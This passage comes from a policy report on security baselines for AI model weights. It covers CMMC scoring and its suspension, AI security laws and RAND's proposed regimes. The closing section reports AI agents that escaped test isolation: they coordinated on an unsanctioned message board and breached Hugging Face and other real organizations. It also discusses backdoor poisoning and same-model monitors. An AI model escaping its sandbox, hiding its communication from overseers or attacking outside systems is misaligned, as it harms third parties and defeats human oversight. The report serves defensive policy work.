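| 3 | CUI for the most critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Defense Department assessors, every three years |

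Contractors choose and pay the private firms that certify them at Level 2, which gives those firms some reason to be lenient. The government itself assesses contractors for Level 3, but only after a private firm has certified them at Level 2.

At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. If nobody does, the Department of War treats a Level 2 self-assessment as lapsed. The affirmation partly makes up for the long gap between assessments, because an executive who signs it can't later claim that compliance was the IT department's responsibility.

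### Scoring a machine shop

Suppose a machine shop makes submarine valve parts from Navy drawings marked as CUI, and so needs Level 2. Under the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the shop starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on how much the gap endangers the data. A shop that met none of the requirements would score well below zero.

| Gap at the shop | Points lost | Can the repair wait? |
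|---|---|---|
| It doesn't scan its computers for known vulnerabilities | 5 | No |
| Only administrators and remote users need a second proof of identity | 3 | No |
| It encrypts the drawings, but with software the government hasn't validated | 3 | Yes, under a special exception |
| It has never tested its plan for responding to an incident | 1 | Yes |
| Computers don't lock when left idle | 1 | Yes |
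| Nobody gets an alert when activity logging fails | 1 | Yes |
| Network connections stay open after the work ends | 1 | Yes |

The shop loses 15 points and scores 95, which is above the 88 points (80 percent of the total) needed for conditional status. But a company generally can't postpone requirements worth more than one point, and a few of the one-point requirements can't wait either. The shop must therefore start scanning and require a second proof of identity from everyone before it gets any status.

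Once the shop has done both, its score is 103 and it can receive conditional status, which is enough to win the contract. It then has 180 days to close the other five gaps. If it misses the deadline, the status expires and it can't win further contracts that require Level 2. Level 1 has no such grace period, so a company must meet all 15 requirements from the start.

The best idea in the scoring system is its list of repairs that contractors can't postpone. At Y-12, staff could postpone camera repairs because they had classed the cameras as less than critical. Under CMMC, the government decides which faults are serious. An AI regulator could let a developer postpone updating its training records but not removing an ordinary employee's permission to export model weights.

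### Where the attacker comes in

The requirements at Levels 1 and 2 are lists of controls, and none describes an attacker. They were evidently written with ordinary hackers and careless employees in mind, but a contractor can meet every one without learning how capable an intruder it should expect.

Level 3 comes closer to an adversary baseline. NIST wrote SP 800-172 for the "advanced persistent threat," a skilled and well-funded attacker who pursues a target over a long period, adapts to the target's defenses and may combine hacking with deception or physical access. NIST assumed that such an attacker may get past the outer defenses, so the publication also covers how to limit the damage and keep operating. It explains how each measure should affect the attacker.

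NIST doesn't specify this attacker's budget, staff or deadline, so its description could fit either OC4 or OC5 on RAND's scale. The Defense Department selected only 24 of the requirements in SP 800-172 for Level 3. It left out the rule that two people must approve critical operations, which is much like the SL5 Standard's rule for model weights.

Suppose the machine shop closes all its gaps and scores 110. A lone professional who steals an employee's password would probably fail, because he would lack the second proof of identity. A foreign intelligence service might instead use a flaw in the shop's remote-access software that the vendor doesn't know about. That attack would work even if the shop scanned every week and installed every update on time, so an assessor who confirms that the shop repairs known flaws learns little about how well it would withstand such an attack.

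A low score is better evidence of weak security than a high score is of strong security. Even an attacker of modest skill could probably break into a company that doesn't scan its systems or install updates, but a perfect score doesn't prove that a strong attacker would fail. Adding up points also misrepresents how break-ins work, since an intruder needs only one route and gains nothing from the company's other faults. CMMC partly corrects for this because good marks elsewhere can't make up for the most serious gaps.

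Level 3 requires penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems, at least once a year. This is CMMC's closest equivalent to the mock attacks at nuclear weapons sites. However, a company meets the requirement by holding the test, and the rule doesn't specify how skilled the testers must be or what they must fail to reach. An AI regulator that wanted evidence about a named attacker would have to specify both. It might give ten experienced testers three months and an ordinary employee's account, and fail the developer if they managed to copy any usable part of the weights. Even then, a pass would be good evidence that the developer could stop an OC3 attacker, but only suggestive evidence that it could stop an OC4 team with ten times the people.

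The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has made a similar criticism of CMMC. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said at a conference in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. She also complained that the program did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient. A list written for office networks would leave gaps at an AI developer too. For example, RAND's SL4 caps the rate at which data can leave, but none of the 110 requirements does.

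The specialists MeriTalk interviewed for *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* disagreed about whether to make limited changes to certification or shift toward measuring security outcomes. An AI regulator would need both a list of required controls and attack tests that measure outcomes. Checking the controls is cheap and catches the basic faults that the 2019 audit found, while attack tests are expensive and would be wasted on a company that hasn't yet fixed basic problems such as weak passwords.

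### Suspended four months before the deadline

CMMC was to take effect in four phases. Phase I required only self-assessments in most cases. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have made outside certification a normal condition of contracts involving CUI. Phase III would have added Level 3 a year later, and Phase IV would have extended the program to all covered contracts in November 2028.

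On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II and every later milestone and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. A binding memo of September 3 required contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from contracts and solicitations. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that officials also may not require Level 3 assessments during the pause. Contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements, but most of them again assess their own compliance, and government assessors check a selected few.

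Davies gave cost as a main reason. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), had put the cost of a small company's Level 2 certification at only about $105,000. That estimate left out the cost of the security measures themselves because officials reasoned that contractors already had to have them.

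That difference in accounting matters more than either total. If the Small Business Administration's two figures describe similar companies, suspending certification saves only about a third of the expense, because the rest remains when a company assesses itself. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, relays a Federal News Network investigation of the responses that the task force received from industry and others. Respondents often cited the cost of software licenses, specialized systems and documentation, though some also cited the assessors' fees. Much of this spending goes toward requirements that contractors have had to meet since 2017, so a company that suddenly finds them expensive may not have been meeting them.

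Small companies still have a fair complaint about cost. At a House hearing on November 18, the head of a five-person firm testified that it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay an assessor and fix whatever was needed to pass. Witnesses also said the government marked too much information as CUI, or marked it unclearly, so companies had to secure whole packages of data for the sake of a few pages. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining company in Georgia, who said contractors can't protect information properly when the government "has not clearly identified what requires protection in the first place." The Inspector General had reported much the same problem seven years earlier.

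Frontier AI developers could afford a bill of this size far more easily. Marking would also be easier for them, at least for weights, because everyone can agree on which files contain the weights. Deciding which research ideas to mark would be as hard as deciding which drawings count as CUI.

### Too few assessors

The other main reason for the pause was a shortage of assessors. The Defense Department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would need a private firm to certify them at Level 2. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. It also cites a GAO warning that the department had not shown this workforce could meet demand.

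The rule requires at least two certified assessors on each team, so 633 people make about 316 teams. To assess 76,600 companies every three years, each team would have to finish about 81 assessments a year, or one every three working days. That isn't realistic for a review covering 110 requirements. The phased schedule was meant to give the assessment industry time to grow, but private firms had little reason to train assessors for a deadline the government might move, as it then did.

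Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, argued to the task force in favor of the program's market-based approach, but supported changes that would cut duplicate documentation and inconsistent interpretations of the rules. Many contractors seem to have kept working on CMMC despite the pause in Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 percent of respondents to a 2026 Redspin survey were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it. Redspin sells these assessments, and companies that had given up on CMMC were probably less likely to answer.

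By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and possibly a narrower restart of Phase II. The department had not yet approved any of them. Another option was to adopt the third revision of SP 800-171, which NIST published in 2024. The CMMC rule names the second revision, from 2020, so contractors have been preparing to be assessed against an outdated list.

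AI regulators could avoid the shortage by using government assessors, as CMMC does at Level 3. With five or ten frontier developers, one team of specialists could assess each every year. This would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks and pays its own assessor. The government would still need to hire people who understand both computer security and AI training clusters, and would compete for them with the companies they assess.

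### Paying for a false score

While outside certification is suspended, the main penalty for dishonest self-assessment comes from the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits false claims for government money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees who report the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

One of the clearest cases is that of MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defense contractor that paid $4.6 million in 2025. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told it that the true score was minus 142. MORSE did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled a separate case for $875,000.

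On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which had worked for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that for long periods between 2018 and 2024, the companies had no proper security plans for their systems and stored defense information with a cloud provider without making sure that the provider met federal requirements. The government did not allege any theft.

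This is useful for AI security because a developer may never discover that someone has copied its weights, and a regulator that had to prove a theft before imposing a penalty would rarely impose one. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) argues that the return to self-assessment could increase contractors' FCA exposure, since no outside assessor will catch an error before an executive signs.

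But the law is a poor substitute for inspection. ILC's alleged conduct lasted almost seven years before any penalty, and MORSE's false score stood for more than two. The government also relies heavily on insiders coming forward. The act covers claims for government money, so a developer that sells nothing to the government could make false statements about its security without violating it. A general AI security law would need its own penalty for false affirmations, and probably a reward for whistleblowers.

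### Section 1513: a framework for AI suppliers

Congress has begun to extend this system to AI. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The department must then write the framework into its procurement rules and CMMC, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

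The definition of covered technology goes well beyond ordinary government data. *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, by OSIbeyond, a company that sells CMMC services, lists source code, model weights, training data and algorithms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, says the framework will cover workforce risks, supply chains, tampering, and the theft of systems and data. The framework will also have to consider the risk of slowing progress. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements.

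These are mostly things that could go wrong. The officials who write the framework will still have to decide whether a supplier must protect its model weights from a criminal gang or from a foreign intelligence service. If they only add AI measures to the CMMC list, meeting the requirements will still be weak evidence that a supplier can stop any particular attacker.

It is also unclear which copies of a model the framework would protect. Its stated purpose, as quoted in Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*, is "to mitigate risks to the Department of Defense from the use of such technologies." On a narrow reading, this covers only tampering with the copy that soldiers use and leaks of the data they enter. A broader reading also covers theft of the developer's commercial copy, because an enemy with the weights can search them for weaknesses in the model the military depends on. The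 broader reading better explains the references to theft and model weights, but a developer that wanted to limit its costs would argue for the narrow one.

The suspension of CMMC makes the framework's future harder to predict. If an AI extension took effect under the current rules, contractors would assess their own compliance, except for the few that government assessors select. A companion provision, described in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department 180 days to develop a security policy for AI systems and until August 31, 2026 to report on threats and protective measures. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so it can revise either provision before the department finishes its work.

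### Which copies of the weights CMMC reaches

Without section 1513, CMMC covers few of a developer's model weights. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, the Defense Department's procurement rule, defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) as information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit an agency to control that information.

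| Version of the model | Does CMMC apply? |
|---|---|
| The commercial model that serves the public | No, because it involves no government information |
| A copy on the developer's own server, which analyzes Navy CUI under a contract | Yes, but because of the Navy's data |
| A version further trained on Navy CUI | Probably, since the model might reproduce parts of the documents |
| A model trained for the department under a contract | Only if some law, regulation or policy calls for protecting it |

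Cloud services that contractors use to hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) fall under separate federal requirements, so a developer that offered its model as such a service might never need a CMMC status for it. Export controls on the model's weights would not by themselves make the weights CUI, because even export-controlled information is CUI only if the government, or someone acting on its behalf, holds it.

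A developer can legally shrink the covered area further. Contractors often put all their CUI on a separate network so that assessors don't have to examine the rest of the company. This saves the machine shop money and also protects the Navy's drawings, since no copies should remain outside that network. An AI developer that did the same would earn an accurate certificate, but the commercial copy of its weights would remain the easier target, as it can under other government contracts.

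The department could fix this by basing the scope on the weights instead of the data. Any system that stores or runs a covered model would then have to meet the standard, whoever the customer was. CMMC already covers equipment that protects CUI, such as a firewall, even if the equipment holds none itself. An equivalent rule for AI developers would cover the server that manages employees' accounts, the tools that send new code to the model's machines, and any software agent with permission to use those machines.

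## AI security rules and proposals that draw on these regimes

Some AI rules and commitments already cover a developer's commercial models, whoever the customer is. Most are recent, several are voluntary, and few specify how strong an attacker the developer must withstand.

### What developers promise to withstand

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company plans to do from what it believes the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers provide protection at roughly SL4 on RAND's scale. But for its own such models, it promises protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3, which combine limits on what models will answer with security controls around the weights.

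When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy required security controls to stop attackers that included criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It did not require them to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, says the company now aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," but can't assure a specific level of effectiveness. Most attackers are presumably amateurs and criminals, so a developer could achieve this aim and still be unable to stop a capable intelligence service from stealing its weights.

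Anthropic's reason for not promising SL4 is competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company once committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to do more when it is confident its competitors are doing the same, and it thinks having outside bodies govern every frontier developer is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations.

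Under the SL4 recommendation, the set of attackers that developers defend against can also shrink as more parties join a credible safety regime. Anthropic would have developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime and stop treating its members as threats to each other's model weights. That seems optimistic, since governments that sign agreements with each other also spy on each other.

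Nevo compared what two other developers had promised as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 security, which would not protect against crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both assessments are now dated, because DeepMind issued a new version of its framework in September 2025 and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. DeepMind's use of RAND's scale had the advantage that anyone could look up which attackers the company planned to stop.

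### What the law adds

| Instrument | Legal force | Attackers the developer must consider |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | The developer names them, and must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Internal or external parties," of no stated strength |
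| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Much as in California, whose law it largely follows after amendment |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | The main terms concern oversight inside the company |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an adversary baseline. A company that signs it must set a "security goal" that identifies the attackers its defenses should stop, based on its models' current and expected capabilities. The code sets a minimum, but the developer decides whether to also defend against the attackers that would cost the most to stop, such as foreign intelligence services.

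California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to follow it. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. The legal duty is an improvement on voluntary promises, but because precise commitments are easier to break, it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, such as protection against "most attackers" instead of "SL4."

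Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on September 29. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own plan, but can't tell whether the plan is good enough without an agreed description of the attacker it must stop.

None of these instruments requires a developer to withstand a foreign state.

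### What RAND found in older regimes

Mitch and colleagues looked for a better model in US rules on chemical plants, nuclear power, the electric grid, classified contracts, defense contractors' networks, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. They count seven regimes but list eight. They did not study nuclear weapons sites, pathogen laboratories or SCIFs. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at AI developers at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

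The study identifies four elements of a working regime and uses cases to show what happens when one is weak. The elements are leadership with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement.

- **Authority.** The electric industry's reliability council ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't follow them. The council lobbied for legal powers and got them in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history.
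- **Staff.** The number of federal investigators for health privacy fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to just 60, while breaches and complaints rose sharply.
- **Verification.** Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards failed to detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious faults received certificates.
- **Enforcement.** Regulators seldom used their harshest penalties. They usually let companies fix problems first, as DHS did with chemical plants.

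Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data on how well companies under regulation resist attacks to tell which approach produces the best security. Their four elements are a sensible checklist for getting companies to follow rules, but the study can't show that following a particular set of rules would have kept out a particular attacker.

### SAFE-AI, the mandatory model

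RAND's most demanding proposal is a law called SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI). Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that now works with developers voluntarily, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee CAISI's major decisions and set the compute thresholds. Mitch and colleagues suggest three tiers.

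| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | A security plan to stop state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A security plan to meet baseline standards, and yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ | Registration, baseline standards and self-certification |

A developer would register its model and report the compute. In the upper two tiers, it might then have to assess its vulnerabilities and submit a plan for approval. The developer would have to report serious incidents to the regulator within 72 hours. It would cover lesser ones in a quarterly report, which would also include figures such as how quickly it detects intrusions. Employees could report violations confidentially.

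One of SAFE-AI's suggested standards is to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or tampering with model weights. "Sophisticated" is vague, but the proposal's notes tie these standards to SL3 and SL4, which stop short of defending against states' top-priority operations.

The lower tiers are less convincing. The notes suggest that the baseline standards could match SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Taken literally, this would require a graduate student who trained a small general-purpose model to protect it from organized crime. The authors presumably don't intend this, since they want duties to be proportionate to risk. A law could exempt Tier 3 from everything except registration.

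A developer that failed an audit would get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical fault or 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, it could face fines from $100,000 for late paperwork to $10 million for systemic failures, plus perhaps $5 million a day until it fixed them. The regulator could also halt training and publish the company's name.

The proposal caps fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the cap would be $400 million, and fines for a critical violation would reach it after 78 days. But a start-up that had raised billions from investors and had no revenue would have a cap of zero. Basing the cap on spending instead would avoid this problem. The power to halt training would probably matter more than fines to either company, because a few weeks' delay could let a rival overtake it.

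### Checking the compute lines

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations still covers very large training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish this figure for their best models, so outsiders can't say exactly how many have crossed the threshold since, though a regulator with a registry could.

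Models below the Tier 1 threshold are the bigger problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in January 2025 R1 rivaled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek published the weights, so it had no need to guard them. But a company that trained an equally efficient model and kept the weights private would be in Tier 2 and would face no government penetration tests.

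Training compute doesn't rise steadily even within one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, the earlier and less capable model.

The 10²³ threshold has the opposite fault. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, so Tier 2 would begin below a model that is now obsolete. If a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training at 10²³ operations would cost about $140,000, which a university department could afford, while training at 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. Tier 2 would impose the same yearly audit on everyone between those two thresholds. Since Mitch and colleagues offer the thresholds only as illustrations, the board could raise the lower one and keep the power to move an unusually capable model into Tier 1.

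### Federal authorization and industry certification

RAND's second model, SecureAI, would apply only to developers whose AI models federal agencies use. It wouldn't need a new law. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and officials would write it into procurement rules. SecureAI would run through an extension of FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. A developer would choose an accredited private assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorization that might last two years.

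The required security level would depend on the sensitivity of the government's data. Models used on personnel records would need SL1 to SL3, those used on law enforcement or infrastructure data SL4, and those used on Secret or Top Secret data SL5. The SL5 requirement is stricter than anything in SAFE-AI, but Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The government already uses commercial models for classified work, so under this requirement it would have to stop, wait or issue waivers.

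Another weakness of SecureAI is that a later administration could drop it as easily as the Pentagon suspended CMMC. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues cited the move to outside assessment of defense contractors as a lesson learned from the failures of self-assessment. The Pentagon reversed much of that move the next year without a vote in Congress.

The third model is an industry body, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its standards, accept audits by accredited firms and fix any faults. The organization could withdraw a certificate and publish the reason. Developers know their own systems best, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. But they would also be writing rules that could delay their own products. The electric industry had a similar arrangement and eventually asked Congress for legal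 powers.

RAND rates these three models and a fourth option, in which companies regulate themselves and the government helps with standards, intelligence and testing.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
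| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgments about hypothetical programs, and SAFE-AI's top mark for security rests partly on its wide coverage.

### Borrowed parts

SAFE-AI's procedure closely resembles that of CFATS, with registration, tiers, security plans and a chance to correct faults before a fine. Like CFATS, it uses a formula to decide who is covered and sets performance standards for those who are. The main difference is that DHS never required chemical plants to defeat a specified attacker, whereas SAFE-AI specifies a state attacker, a rough version of the nuclear design basis threat.

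The penetration tests serve the same purpose as mock attacks at nuclear weapons sites. The National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA already offer free penetration tests to defense contractors. Publishing violators' names follows the example of the health department's list of data breaches, which critics call the "wall of shame." SecureAI combines FedRAMP's authorizations with private assessors, as in CMMC. The industry body resembles the council that payment card companies set up to write their own security standard.

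SAFE-AI leaves out compulsory government vetting, the central requirement of the pathogen rules. RAND treats vetting as a separate voluntary service. A developer could therefore comply fully while relying on private background checks that can't search intelligence files, even though its plan is supposed to stop the states most likely to recruit its staff.

The technical standards for securing AI developers are incomplete. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and found no detailed standard for several measures. These include limits on model output and monitoring of how software interacts with the weights, which are among the measures most specific to AI. NIST is trying to write AI standards faster by publishing very early drafts, which risks locking in a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

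### A national program for SL5

Nevo proposes that the government spend two to three years developing the means to reach SL5, without yet requiring developers to use them, because regulation can't require security measures that no one knows how to build. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work, which has five parts.

1. **Software.** The NSA and CISA would help developers audit their code, and the military research agency DARPA would fund tools that rewrite insecure programs or prove mathematically that they behave as intended.
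2. **Hardware.** Agencies would share some of their own anti-tampering technology, fund more secure chips, and trace where AI hardware comes from and who handles it on the way.
3. **People.** CISA and DCSA would design screening for staff with sensitive access, and developers would get a clear way to report threats against employees.
4. **Buildings.** The government would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, build small prototypes and then build full-scale ones.
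5. **Shared operations.** Government teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, and intelligence agencies would collect and share information on threats to them.

The prototypes would run trained models but not train large ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. That would partly address the weakness of tiers based on testing, though a thief might already have copied the weights.

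The full-scale data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. That arrangement would revive the pressure to fit security requirements to the available budget, which was behind the department's "funding basis threat." The SL5 Standard from Thiergart and colleagues instead leaves construction to the developers.

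### Government attackers and threat reports

Under several proposals, government teams would attack developers' systems to test their security. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose in *AI Integrity* that intelligence agencies test the computers on which developers build and run their models, while private specialists try to corrupt the models themselves. Government teams can imitate state attackers more realistically than most commercial testers can, because some government teams work from classified reports on what those states do.

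Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA team that spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network as a foreign state would, while typical commercial tests take two to three months. One eight-month test a year at each of five developers would occupy more than three teams full time. If each of Nevo's quarterly exercises were that long, the same five developers would need more than 13 teams. A sensible program might combine one long campaign a year with short, narrow tests in between.

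Developers may not want government hackers near their trade secrets, and some will fear that any fault found will lead to more regulation. RAND suggests starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. These exercises are a good way to build trust and train staff, but they can't test whether the defenders would notice an unannounced attack.

The proposals all seem to favor sharing more intelligence, but they disagree on who should do it. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to establish a center where developers and security agencies exchange information. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the hub and having the NSA offer developers voluntary help in detecting threats. RAND suggests CISA or the NSA as the single point of contact. People RAND interviewed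 complained that the government already had too many contact points, so having a single one may matter more than which agency fills the role.

The content of the reports also needs to change. One industry expert told RAND that the government mostly sends technical details companies can get elsewhere, but executives need to know which states are targeting them and how badly those states want the weights. Such an assessment would effectively give developers an adversary baseline even without a law, though it would not oblige them to meet it.

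### Objections

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules could slow research and help competitors in China. Researchers on an isolated network, for instance, can't install a new tool whenever they like. Nevo replies that building the tools for SL5 doesn't slow anyone down until somebody decides to use them. That is true of the research program, but it doesn't settle whether a mandate to use the tools would slow research.

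Anthropic's experience gives some evidence of the difficulty. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure how much productivity it would lose, and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on comparable physical protections, and the roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity. A regulator should ask more than one company for that figure before deciding how much isolation to require.

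Security rules can also protect large companies from new competitors, as small defense contractors have found. Carefully chosen tiers address most of this concern, because a developer that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford a security team, while one that spends $140,000 usually can't. A small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply is a harder case. If theft of that model could kill thousands of people, the company should still have to secure it, but its small budget is a reason to help it pay.

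A third concern is that the government may not be competent to do any of this. RAND notes that officials may lack the expertise to regulate AI and that CISA's attack teams lost staff in early 2025. Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISI a legal basis and at least $84 million a year. That is less than the estimated cost of the chips for one training run at the Tier 1 threshold. The small number of frontier developers would at least keep the job manageable.

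Skeptics can also point out that nobody has shown that a stolen model caused a catastrophe. RAND concedes that AI has little precedent of this kind and concludes that the right approach depends on how dangerous policymakers expect the technology to become. Much of the security would take years to build, however, which weakens the case for waiting for proof. Commercial losses would not necessarily provide that proof either. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, which would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

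### When the attacker is the developer's own model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations since April during misconfigured tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

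These incidents show that isolation failed at two leading developers, and that software already inside a developer's network can attack systems outside it. They happened during tests of hacking ability, and METR concluded that the Hugging Face attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked, so they don't show that models are trying to escape.

The older baselines don't cover the possibility that the protected asset might itself attack the security around it, as an AI model could by writing malicious code. Plutonium and submarine drawings can't do this. Pathogens are a closer comparison, since laboratories must prevent accidental escapes as well as thefts, but a virus doesn't look for flaws in its containment. The older rules on insiders apply to people, whom the FBI can fingerprint and employers can question.

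RAND's scale, which ranks attackers by people, time and money, has the same gap. By headcount, the 700 agents would fall between OC4, with 100 people, and OC5, with 1,000. Yet they had no spy agency behind them, and running them for a few days would cost far less than paying 700 hackers. Time is an equally poor guide. Anthropic reported in October that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attempts to get past its biological weapons filters in all 24 comparisons. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. That experiment tested the filters, not the security of the weights, but it suggests that a baseline measured in staff and months will understate what a cheap attack can do.

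Some recent documents have started to treat AI systems themselves as a security risk. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as a threat alongside states, human insiders and terrorists. The EU code asks signatories to guard against models copying themselves to outside systems. Anthropic counts both people and AI systems as insiders. It aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior.

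The categories can also overlap, because an outside attacker could turn a model into an insider threat. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and a trigger is far simpler than lasting loyalty to a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable of such loyalty. Still, a developer that vets its engineers but never checks its training data has left itself open to this kind of attack.

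AI agents also weaken controls that work well against people. A rule that two people must approve any change to sensitive code assumes that they won't make the same mistake or collude. Two copies of one model may do either, so a second copy's approval adds little. The same applies to an AI monitor built from the model it watches. Regulators should require each pair to include at least one human or consist of two substantially different systems.

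A baseline for AI developers should therefore describe an agent attacker as specifically as it describes a human one. For example, it could assume 1,000 copies of the developer's most capable model, working together for a week with the permissions its agents normally have. The developer would pass if the copies failed to get a decoy weights file out of the network. The developer would have to run this test on machines with no physical connection to the internet, since the July attack began in an environment that was also supposed to be isolated.

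## Who does what: operators and the state compared

A baseline defines which attackers a developer should withstand, whether human spies or AI agents. Someone still has to vet the staff, approve and test the defenses, respond to real alarms and pay for all of this. The table compares how the six regimes divide these jobs. It describes CFATS as it worked until July 2023 and CMMC as it works during the Pentagon's suspension.

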